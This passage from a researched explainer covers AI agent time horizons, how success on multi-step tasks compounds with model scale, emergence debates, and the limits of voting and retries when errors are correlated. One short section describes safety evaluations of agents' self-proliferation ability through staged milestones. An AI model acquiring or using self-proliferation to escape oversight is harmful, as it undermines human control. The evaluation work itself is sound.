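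For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon of any model at the time, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The table shows four of these methods, before and after Barry's correction for errors in the recorded task lengths. Most of the uncorrected values are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

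| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11 h | 1 h 17 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, one shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h | 1 h 8 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

The corrected 50% horizons are all between about 7 and 8 hours, so part of the disagreement between the curves came from errors in the task lengths. The shared slope implied by these figures is about 0.84, almost the same as the slope of the logistic curve in the one-hour table.

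Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Removing the 34 of the 228 tasks that have public descriptions lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on five machine-learning research tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated Barry's test on more agents and also found that a shared slope predicted better, on 11 of their 12 measures. Their own curve predicted even better, but for the strongest agents it is nearly the same as the logistic curve.

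More flexible curves give less consistent results. Gulyas, in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (2026), required only that success never rise with task length. On held-out data, the average squared error was 0.112, compared with 0.121 for the logistic. The method also put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 1.5 hours, more than twice METR's figure. Barry tried the same method, and it wasn't among his best performers. The two may have got different results because they held out data differently. If similar tasks end up in both the fitting data and the test data, a flexible curve can lower its test error by fitting the quirks of particular tasks.

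### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the 50% horizon

Barry found that a model can get a longer 50% horizon by failing more of the easy tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and most of the data are near that length. A logistic curve with slope 1 through that point predicts 99.6% success on one-minute tasks and 50% on four-hour tasks.

Now suppose that the agent actually fails about 2% of one-minute tasks. The fitting method penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 counts ten times as much as one with a predicted probability of 1 in 2. The fitted curve therefore flattens to a slope of about 0.6, which predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks. This flatter curve passes through the same point at one hour but does not fall to 50% until ten hours. The estimated horizon has grown from four hours to ten, although the agent's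 results on long tasks have not changed.

This is limited for a weaker agent because the suite has many tasks well beyond its horizon, and its failures on them keep the curve low. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so for an agent with a horizon near 12 hours, little keeps the far end of the curve low.

To check the size of the effect, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, which would matter to a user who wants to hand over short tasks.

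### Tasks longer than any in the suite

By May 2026, the strongest agents had reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that month, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer to finish and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of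 the results useful.

Without results from long tasks, the forecast depends entirely on the choice of curve. For example, an agent with a 16-hour horizon might attempt a task that would take a person a month, or 160 working hours. Under a constant failure rate, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. It would succeed 6% of the time under the Weibull curve from the one-hour table, and 13% under the logistic curve.

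All three forecasts assume that difficulty keeps rising with task length as it has so far. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should. For tasks longer than a day, there could be another flat stretch like the one they found between 2 and 30 minutes, or a steep one, and a check that assumes a straight line would miss either.

Month-long work also differs in kind from shorter work. METR's long tasks are supposed to be single pieces of work in which later parts depend on earlier ones. It doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Kwa adds that most month-long human tasks involve working with other people, and none of METR's tasks did when he wrote his note in early 2026. He points out that it is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could finish a three-year project alone or only with the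 feedback a manager would normally give.

Data from real work provide a rough check on the curves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the longer tasks typically take twice as long, we can use each curve to predict success on them from success on the shorter tasks.

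| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | 13% | 35% |
| Constant failure rate | 5% | 21% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 11% | 31% |
| Logistic, slope 0.83 | 14% | 32% |

The constant failure rate predicts far too little success in both months, while the other two curves are close. Two task lengths are too few to choose between those two, and the pool mixes tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

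These figures also show how much the horizon depends on the kind of task. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours puts the 50% horizon at roughly two hours, whereas METR's standard curve, months earlier, gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours. The two measurements use different agents and different ways of judging success, but the sixfold gap between them is larger than any gap Barry found between curves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

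### Claims of 99% reliability

Much useful work needs a success rate of 99% or more. If the shape of the curve stays the same and horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 24 months with a constant failure rate. It would take about 32 months with a logistic curve of slope 0.83 and about 41 months with a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

The uncertainty is greater for a particular model. Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction for errors in task lengths, imply three different 99% horizons from the same runs: about two minutes with a shared slope, 19 seconds with the model's own slope and 8 seconds with the Weibull curve.

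Whether the 99% horizon has grown or shrunk depends on whether models are fitted with separate slopes or a shared one. By METR's formula, the horizons it published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, imply a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds. With separate slopes, the 99% horizon therefore halved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon grew twelvefold. With a shared slope, the 99% horizon grew about eightfold. The halving is probably an artefact of Opus 4.6's flat curve, since Barry's test favours a shared slope. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. This is reasonable if the curve's shape is stable, but it does not establish their current level.

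Two of Barry's other curves show that the middle of the data constrains the extremes very little. Under the curve with a 99.5% ceiling, an agent can't complete even the shortest tasks 99.9% of the time. The other, the Cauchy curve, falls very gradually at both ends. If it has a one-hour 50% horizon and the same slope there as the Weibull and logistic curves in the table, its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, similar to theirs. But its 99% horizon is a few billionths of a billionth of a second, which is effectively zero.

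Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Better data would require measuring short tasks directly. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. An agent that failed 1% of such tasks would still complete all 300 about 5% of the time, so a smaller set couldn't reliably show whether it meets the standard. Almost all of the tasks would also need to be scored correctly. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

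A 99% horizon describes tasks drawn at random from a pool, but a user often has one particular task in mind. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet it was dependable on some tasks of that length, judging by a handful of runs. If the task repeats, such as a weekly report, the user can run the agent on it and count the failures without fitting a curve. If 300 runs produce no failures, the failure rate on that task is probably below 1%.

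## Hard steps and capability thresholds as models grow

A curve of success rate against task length describes a single agent. To forecast when models will manage a task they fail today, an evaluator has to measure success on that same task as models grow. The success rate might rise gradually over several generations of models, or it might jump from near zero to near 100% between one model and the next. A jump would give developers little warning before a model gained a dangerous ability.

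### The width of the rise

Suppose that a step's odds of success grow in proportion to scale, meaning the model's size or training computation. If the odds are even at some scale, they are 2 to 1 at twice that scale and 10 to 1 at ten times. The step's success rate is then a logistic function of the logarithm of scale:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the distance from the scale at which the step succeeds half the time, and each unit of x is a 2.7-fold increase in scale. The step reaches 10% at x = −2.2 and 90% at x = 2.2, so its rise is 4.4 units wide, an 81-fold increase in scale. The table gives this width for longer tasks. The steps are independent in every row except the last.

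| Task | Width of the rise from 10% to 90% | Width as growth in scale | Delay of the 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4.4 units | 81-fold | none |
| Two equal steps | 3.7 units | 40-fold | 0.9 units |
| Ten equal steps | 3.2 units | 24-fold | 2.6 units |
| 100 equal steps | 3.1 units | 22-fold | 5.0 units |
| Nine equal steps and one that is 5 units harder | 4.1 units | 58-fold | 5.1 units |
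| Ten steps that always succeed or fail together | 4.4 units | 81-fold | none |

A task with ten equal steps succeeds half the time when each step succeeds 93% of the time. Reaching 93% per step takes a model 14 times as large as one that gets a single step right half the time.

With one harder step, the task's curve nearly matches that step's curve. When the hard step reaches 50%, each of the other nine succeeds more than 99% of the time, and all nine succeed together 94% of the time. The task therefore reaches 50% 5.1 units later than an easy step does, and the hard step accounts for 5 of those units. The inequality for unequal steps gives the penalty at a single scale, but forecasting the threshold requires knowing the scale at which the hardest step reaches 50%.

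If a single cause makes all the steps of a task succeed or fail together, the task's success rate follows the same curve as one step's as models grow, so a hundred-step task becomes solvable at the same scale as a one-step task.

### Why more steps barely steepen the curve

Let s be the model's scale divided by the scale at which one step succeeds half the time. Each step succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + 1/s), so n independent steps all succeed with probability (1 + 1/s)^(−n). For long tasks this is close to e^(−n/s), which reaches 10% at s = n/2.30 and 90% at s = n/0.105. The second scale is about 22 times the first for every n, and the natural logarithm of 22 is 3.1. A task with ten times as many steps needs a model about ten times as large for the same success rate, but the rise from 10% to 90% never spans less than about 3.1 units of natural log scale.

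Progress on a long task still looks sudden compared with progress on its individual steps. While success on a ten-step task climbs from 10% to 90%, success on each step rises only from 79% to 99%. Charted over the same range of models, step success flattens out near the top while task success rises steeply.

The limit of 3.1 depends on how fast step failures shrink with scale. In the logistic model, the failure rate of a step that already rarely fails halves whenever scale doubles, which is a power law. If failures shrink faster than any power law, as they do when a step's success curve follows a cumulative normal distribution, compounding narrows the rise more. The rise for a ten-step task is then 58% as wide as for a single step, and the rise for a 100-step task is 42% as wide, compared with 73% and 70% under the logistic model.

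One recent measurement favours a power law between model size and error per step. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, trained image-generating models that read a question as a picture and write their working onto the same picture, frame by frame. The error rate per step on text tasks fell from 17.4% for the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, to 3.7% for the largest, with 458 million. A power law fitted only to models of up to 130 million parameters predicted the largest model's error to within 2%.

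These figures imply an exponent of about 0.38, so the error falls much more slowly than in the table, where the exponent is 1. If the steps were independent and the law continued to hold, a ten-step task would reach 50% success at about 95 million parameters and a hundred-step task at about 39 billion. The ten-step task would need a model 2,600 times as large to go from 10% to 90% success.

### Why benchmarks rise gradually

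A benchmark's score is an average over tasks, and different tasks usually have different hardest steps. Suppose those steps are spread evenly over 15 units of scale, and each task's curve follows its hardest step. Each task's success rate then rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units, but the benchmark's average takes 12.5 units to make the same rise. In the middle of that range, only about three tasks in ten have success rates between 10% and 90%. The rest are nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

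A benchmark score may jump if all the tasks share one hardest step, such as logging in to a website, because success rates on all of them rise together when models learn that step. Even if the average score rises smoothly, a particular task may have a sharp threshold.

### The emergence debate of 2022 and 2023

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored near zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues considered compounding as an explanation. If a grader accepts only a fully correct answer, steady improvement on the individual steps may not show in the score until the model gets most of them right.

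Wei and colleagues judged this explanation incomplete because it doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance, and because sharp rises also occur on classification tasks, where the model gives only one short answer. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance, while PaLM scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. In terms of the scale model, this looks like one hard step. They also suggested that a problem with many sequential steps might need a network with a matching number of layers, which would set a threshold without any compounding of errors.

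In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made compounding the main explanation. Their steps are the tokens of the answer. If a model with N parameters gets one token right with probability exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a constant and α is negative, it gets L independent tokens right with probability

exp(−(N/c)^α)^L

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" models the chance of a fully correct answer as per-token accuracy raised to the power of the answer's length, though a footnote acknowledges that the tokens aren't really independent. On two arithmetic tasks, the GPT-3 family's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target grew longer, as the formula predicts. With larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance. When answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of having to be perfect,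 performance improved smoothly with model size.

In their formula, lengthening the answer from one digit to five shifts the accuracy curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis, because multiplying the exponent by L has the same effect as replacing c with c × L^(1/|α|). The jump looks abrupt for other reasons, including two that they name. A small test set can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero, and the models are few and far apart in size. The four GPT-3 models they used had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last gap is 26-fold, and in the scale model a ten-step task goes from 10% to 90% over a 24-fold increase in size, so that whole rise could fall between the two largest models.

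More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labeled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's stated probabilities, the jumps in performance disappeared.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve when the model has learned nothing about the questions. On four-choice questions, a model that always puts all its confidence on the first option scores 1.5 on average, while one that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the digit-counting metric because it rewards answers that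 look like the correct one. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a single wrong digit, so for that person the threshold is real. The useful part of the argument is the suggestion that smooth step rates could predict that threshold.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, treated skills as the steps of a task. If a model has probability p of learning each of n skills at every moment of training and never forgets one, it has learned all n by time t with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. They conclude that tasks needing more skills emerge more sharply. The table tests this conclusion with p = 1%.

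| Skills needed | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Growth in training time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 69 | 229 | 22-fold |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 2.9-fold |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 1.8-fold |

The rise gets longer, from about 219 to 306 moments of training, but shorter relative to the time already spent, so it becomes sharper only on a logarithmic axis. On that axis it keeps narrowing as n grows, unlike in the scale model, because the chance that a skill is still missing falls exponentially with training time rather than as a power law.

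Okawa and colleagues also trained a small image generator on coloured shapes and asked for combinations absent from the training data. Around the 40th pass through the data, it suddenly learned to produce small blue triangles. It had learned shape and size early but learned colour only at the end, so colour was a bottleneck, and the sudden rise in accuracy mostly reflects that one skill. The experiment can't show whether the three properties fail independently, because the accuracy score is calculated by multiplying three separate scores.

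In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. Under this hypothesis, a task that needs several skills becomes solvable when the model learns the least used of them, so performance on the task jumps at that scale, however many other skills it needs. The average loss still falls smoothly because each small increase in scale adds a few skills that matter for a few examples.

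Michaud and colleagues reproduced this with a network trained on 500 small puzzles that appeared with very unequal frequency. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, while its average loss fell along a power law. Real language models fit the pattern less well. In the Pythia family, the prediction of most tokens improved at several scales rather than one, which they attribute to tokens that draw on several skills. In their account, though, each of those skills lowers the loss on a token additively, whereas a model with only half the skills a task requires still fails the task.

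### Predicting thresholds from the steps

These models all imply that an evaluator could measure the steps on small AI models and forecast when a larger one will complete the whole task. Such forecasts have often been wrong, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, gave 20 models questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs. Models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations solved almost none, and larger ones did much better. For each wrong answer, GPT-4o identified the first step that went wrong. The researchers fitted a straight line to the smaller models' results at each step, leaving out the five best models. The line accurately predicted the larger models' results at every intermediate step but not at the last one. The researchers attribute the jump to errors accumulating over the steps.

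Their own step data suggest a different explanation for the date questions. The table shows how often a model got each step right, counting only questions where it had made no earlier mistake.

| Model | Recall the holiday's date | Interpret a phrase such as "the day before yesterday" | Add the days | Convert the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 71% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 68% | 60% | 13% |
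| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 77% | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 74% | 70% |
| o1 | 76% | 84% | 94% | 57% |

Qwen2.5-32B reached the last step, converting a solar date to the lunar calendar, on 14 questions and failed it every time, while DeepSeek-V3 got it right on 16 of 20. Accumulated errors alone would have left this step about as reliable as the others, so the conversion was a bottleneck. Because every question followed the same template, accuracy on the whole set rose with accuracy on this step. You can't predict when the step will improve from a straight line fitted to scores that are nearly all zero.

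The last step also improved most on the zodiac questions, although it required only simple division. EXAONE-32B got it right on 1 of the 11 questions where it had made no earlier mistake, and GPT-4o and o1 got it right every time. These counts are small and depend on GPT-4o's judgment of where each answer went wrong.

Chu and colleagues predicted the step error well, but the average step error doesn't predict success on their word problems. Accuracy on these problems rose from 3.7% at 7.6 million parameters to 78.6% at 130 million. If each problem consisted of independent steps with the average error rate, the smaller model's 3.7% would imply about 17 steps, and the larger model would solve 35%. The steps of word problems may have improved faster than those of the other text tasks. Training also moves the threshold without any change in model size. In another of their experiments, reinforcement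 learning raised a 130-million-parameter model's accuracy from 23.7% to 84.6% on the same kind of problem.

When the models had to answer the word problems without writing out steps, they stayed near 1% at every size. In the scale model, a step 5 units harder than the rest has a 50% chance of success at a capability of 5 units, while ten easy steps that do the same work have a 50% chance of all succeeding at 2.6. Splitting the hard step lowers the threshold even though it adds more places to fail, which may be why writing out the steps helps so much.

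*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to follow nine open models through up to a trillion training tokens. It tested them on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of those tasks, such as changing a verb to its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. Most combinations passed a fixed accuracy threshold after their parts did. This is weak evidence for any particular theory of how skills combine, because getting two things right is never more likely than getting one of them right.

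They also predicted the learning curves of held-out combinations, using other tasks with similar internal representations in the model. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But Liu, Sun and colleagues dropped tasks whose curves hardly moved. These were mostly combinations that involved reversing a word, on which the models usually scored zero throughout training. A forecaster most needs to know whether those tasks would ever become solvable.

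*From Copying to Composition* (2026) shows that models can learn the parts of a task long before they can combine them. The models had to build a word form missing from the prompt, using a stem and features that the prompt showed separately. They could copy the stem and recover each feature hundreds of billions of training tokens before they ranked the correct combination first. Early in training, the closest example in the prompt determined the ending they chose. Of 16 model series, 11 never met the accuracy criterion during the observed training. The missing step was choosing which parts of the prompt to use, and the tests of copying and feature recovery didn't measure it.

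A model may also make progress that tests of its answers don't detect. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually learned internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the task.

The gap between large and small models can be much wider on composed problems than their accuracy on single problems suggests. *CodeWalk* (2026) joins programs into chains and tests models on how the running time of the whole chain grows with the size of its input.

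| Model | One program | Chain length | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 10 | 2.4% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.8% | 10 | 1.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 2 | 29% | 3.8% |

The independent-step formula greatly underestimates the success rate of the two large models, perhaps because the slowest program often determines the running time of the whole chain, so a mistake about a fast one may not matter. It greatly overestimates the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that almost always ran out of time before answering. In a chart of success against model size, these two errors would make the threshold look much sharper than the formula predicts.

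*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two that required little reasoning, and overlong or unreadable answers don't explain the drop. Independent errors could explain some of it, because a task with a 90% success rate passes the three-attempt filter 73% of the time, but a sequence of ten such tasks succeeds only 35% of the time.

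*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests for interference by comparing accuracy on pairs of skills with the product of the separate accuracies. For most pairs in its digit-string experiments, the effect of the first skill was visible in less than 20% of outputs when a second trained skill followed it. *CDR-Bench* (2026) found a case closer to the simple bottleneck model. When models had to detect, locate, classify and correct an unsupported claim, most of the difficulty was in the detailed later steps, and combining them added only a small penalty.

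Safety evaluators have used success rates on individual steps to estimate the chance of successes too rare to observe directly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who divided self-proliferation tasks into milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared state before each one. Two Gemini models failed every unguided run of a task with four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700.

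Another 2024 study, by Højmark and colleagues, found that estimates of this kind can understate the real success rate, which would happen if the milestones shared causes of failure. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 30% of the time. If the milestones are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.8%, and under the scale model the agent would need to grow 12-fold to reach 50%. If the milestones always succeed or fail together, the agent already completes the task 30% of the time and needs to grow only 2.3-fold.

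## Voting and retries when errors are shared

An agent can retry a task it has failed, and a system can ask several models the same question and accept the most common answer. Both methods remove random errors but do little about errors that occur in every attempt.

### Chains and backups

Suppose each of three attempts fails 10% of the time. If the attempts fail independently, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. If half of each attempt's risk comes from a shared cause, as in the beta-factor model with β = 0.5, all three fail about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Adding more attempts, even a hundred, would not lower the rate below 5%, because the shared cause makes them all fail together.

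The same shared cause makes a chain of three necessary steps more reliable.

| Three parts that each fail 10% of the time | Independent failures | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: fails if any part fails | 27% | 19% |
| Majority vote: fails if two or more parts fail | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Backups: fail only if all three parts fail | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When errors are shared, failures are concentrated in fewer runs, which helps a chain of steps. But a backup matters only when the original has failed, and a shared cause is then likely to have made the backup fail too.

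A retry will probably avoid a misreading that happens at random in some runs, but an ambiguous request or a missing skill will affect the next attempt too. METR's repeated runs of the same task mostly ended the same way, so an agent that fails one of those tasks will often fail it again.

Retrying also requires detecting that the first attempt failed. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) includes an imperfect checker in its model of multi-agent systems. Suppose an agent makes an error 10% of the time, a checker catches 90% of the errors, and a retry fails 10% of the time. The final error rate is 1.9%. If the checker shares the agent's blind spot for half of the errors, perhaps because it is the same model, it catches only 45% of them, and the final error rate is 6%. If the errors also come from hard cases in which half the retries fail, the final error rate is 7.8%.

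### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority result.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

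Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this could happen, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers who never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two independently written versions both fail on that input with probability θ², and over all inputs

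P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The two versions fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions with a 1% error rate and the other 20% with a 46% error rate. Its average error rate is 10%, but three attempts at the same question all fail 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% if every question had a 10% error rate. Unlike a shared shock, this kind of dependence doesn't set a minimum failure rate that retries can't get below. Ten attempts all fail less than 0.01% of the time, because each attempt has a 54% chance of getting even a hard question right, though someone still has to pick out the right answer.

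### A million moves without an error

Voting doesn't require a way to recognise the right answer, as long as the right answer is the most common one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution in one go could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, but their success rate dropped to zero with more.

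The system, called MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that fully determines the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes these to the next call. No call includes the reasoning behind earlier moves, so a growing history can't degrade the model's answers.

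For each move, MAKER keeps asking the model until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a 0.1% error rate per call and a required lead of k = 3 votes, MAKER picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the whole solution has about a 0.1% chance of containing any mistake. With k = 2, it errs about once in a million moves, and the whole solution succeeds only 35% of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a puzzle with a thousand times as many moves needs only a few more votes per move.

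Voting on longer pieces of the solution would cost more, because two samples agree only if every move in them matches. Meyerson and colleagues derive a cost formula which implies that, at 99% accuracy per move, voting on pieces of 100 moves costs about twice as much as voting on single moves, and voting on pieces of 1,000 moves costs more than 10,000 times as much.

MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. The error rate rose from around 0.1% to around 10% for answers above about 700 tokens. Such long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which happened much more often than independent errors would explain.

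With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, MAKER got every move right. Meyerson and colleagues had first tested several models on puzzles of different sizes and found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. The independent-step formula therefore nearly fits MAKER's steps, and voting raises the per-step success rate p enough to complete a million steps.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, so the model doesn't have to plan. The only history each call needs is the current position and the previous move. Each move has exactly one right answer, and nearly all the moves are equally easy. An agent looking for the cause of a software bug has none of these advantages. In an early test, a more general version that divided up the work itself solved every five-digit multiplication problem and 95% of six-digit ones, but multiplication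 also has exact answers.

Voting lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer is first to a three-vote lead only 23% of the time. One move in the puzzle came close to this. On move 10,241, some samples read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of its stack. The right answer won after 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues found a few other moves with unusually high error rates and no apparent reason for them.

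Before the full run, they tested whether errors were independent by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves. No move was wrong both times. But at an error rate of 0.1%, each run would contain only about ten errors, so even if the model repeated a quarter of its errors, there would be no overlap about 6% of the time.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, but it does not eliminate them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics questions. The best model answered 83.6% correctly. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so a method that chooses among their answers could score at most 94.8%, even if it chose a correct answer whenever there was one.

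Chen compared this with a one-factor model, in which each question has a difficulty that affects every AI model and each AI model also has its own independent random variation. After Chen set the strength of the shared factor to match how often pairs of AI models failed together, the one-factor model predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1% of questions. Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

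The one-factor model's prediction is correct by construction for two models, but it gets worse as the group grows, because the failure rates of pairs of models, like those of pairs of steps, don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Chen's explanation is a common shock, meaning that every model misses the same few questions. In the one-factor model, the share of questions that all models miss gradually approaches zero as models are added. With a common shock, that share can't fall below the frequency of the shock.

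Seventeen questions is a small number, so the observed rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted one (90% interval). A wrong answer key or a misreading by the automatic grader would also make every model appear to fail. But the pattern also appeared outside mathematics, in a smaller test where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems.

The format of the questions also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen gave the models graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. In multiple-choice form, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on the same 10 of the 79 questions that could be compared, up from none in multiple-choice form. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will probably guess right even if none can work out the answer.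 One lucky guess can't win a majority vote, so the absence of shared failures in a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that voting will work.

In practice, combining models usually gained much less than the ceiling allowed. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group on an easier mix of questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder one, because two weaker models could outvote the strongest.

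Voting worked better among different models of similar accuracy than among repeated answers from the best model. The repeated answers had a high error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models. With three votes each, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics questions, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

### The lowest error rate a vote can reach

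Anchan and Sen calculate how this kind of correlation affects a majority vote. In their main example, all the samples share one outcome, right or wrong, with probability ρ, and are otherwise independent, so ρ is also the correlation between any two samples. If each sample is wrong with probability ε, below one half, the vote's error rate falls toward ρ × ε as votes are added but never goes below it. With a correlation of 0.80 and a 14% error rate per sample, even an unlimited number of votes would leave an error rate of about 11%.

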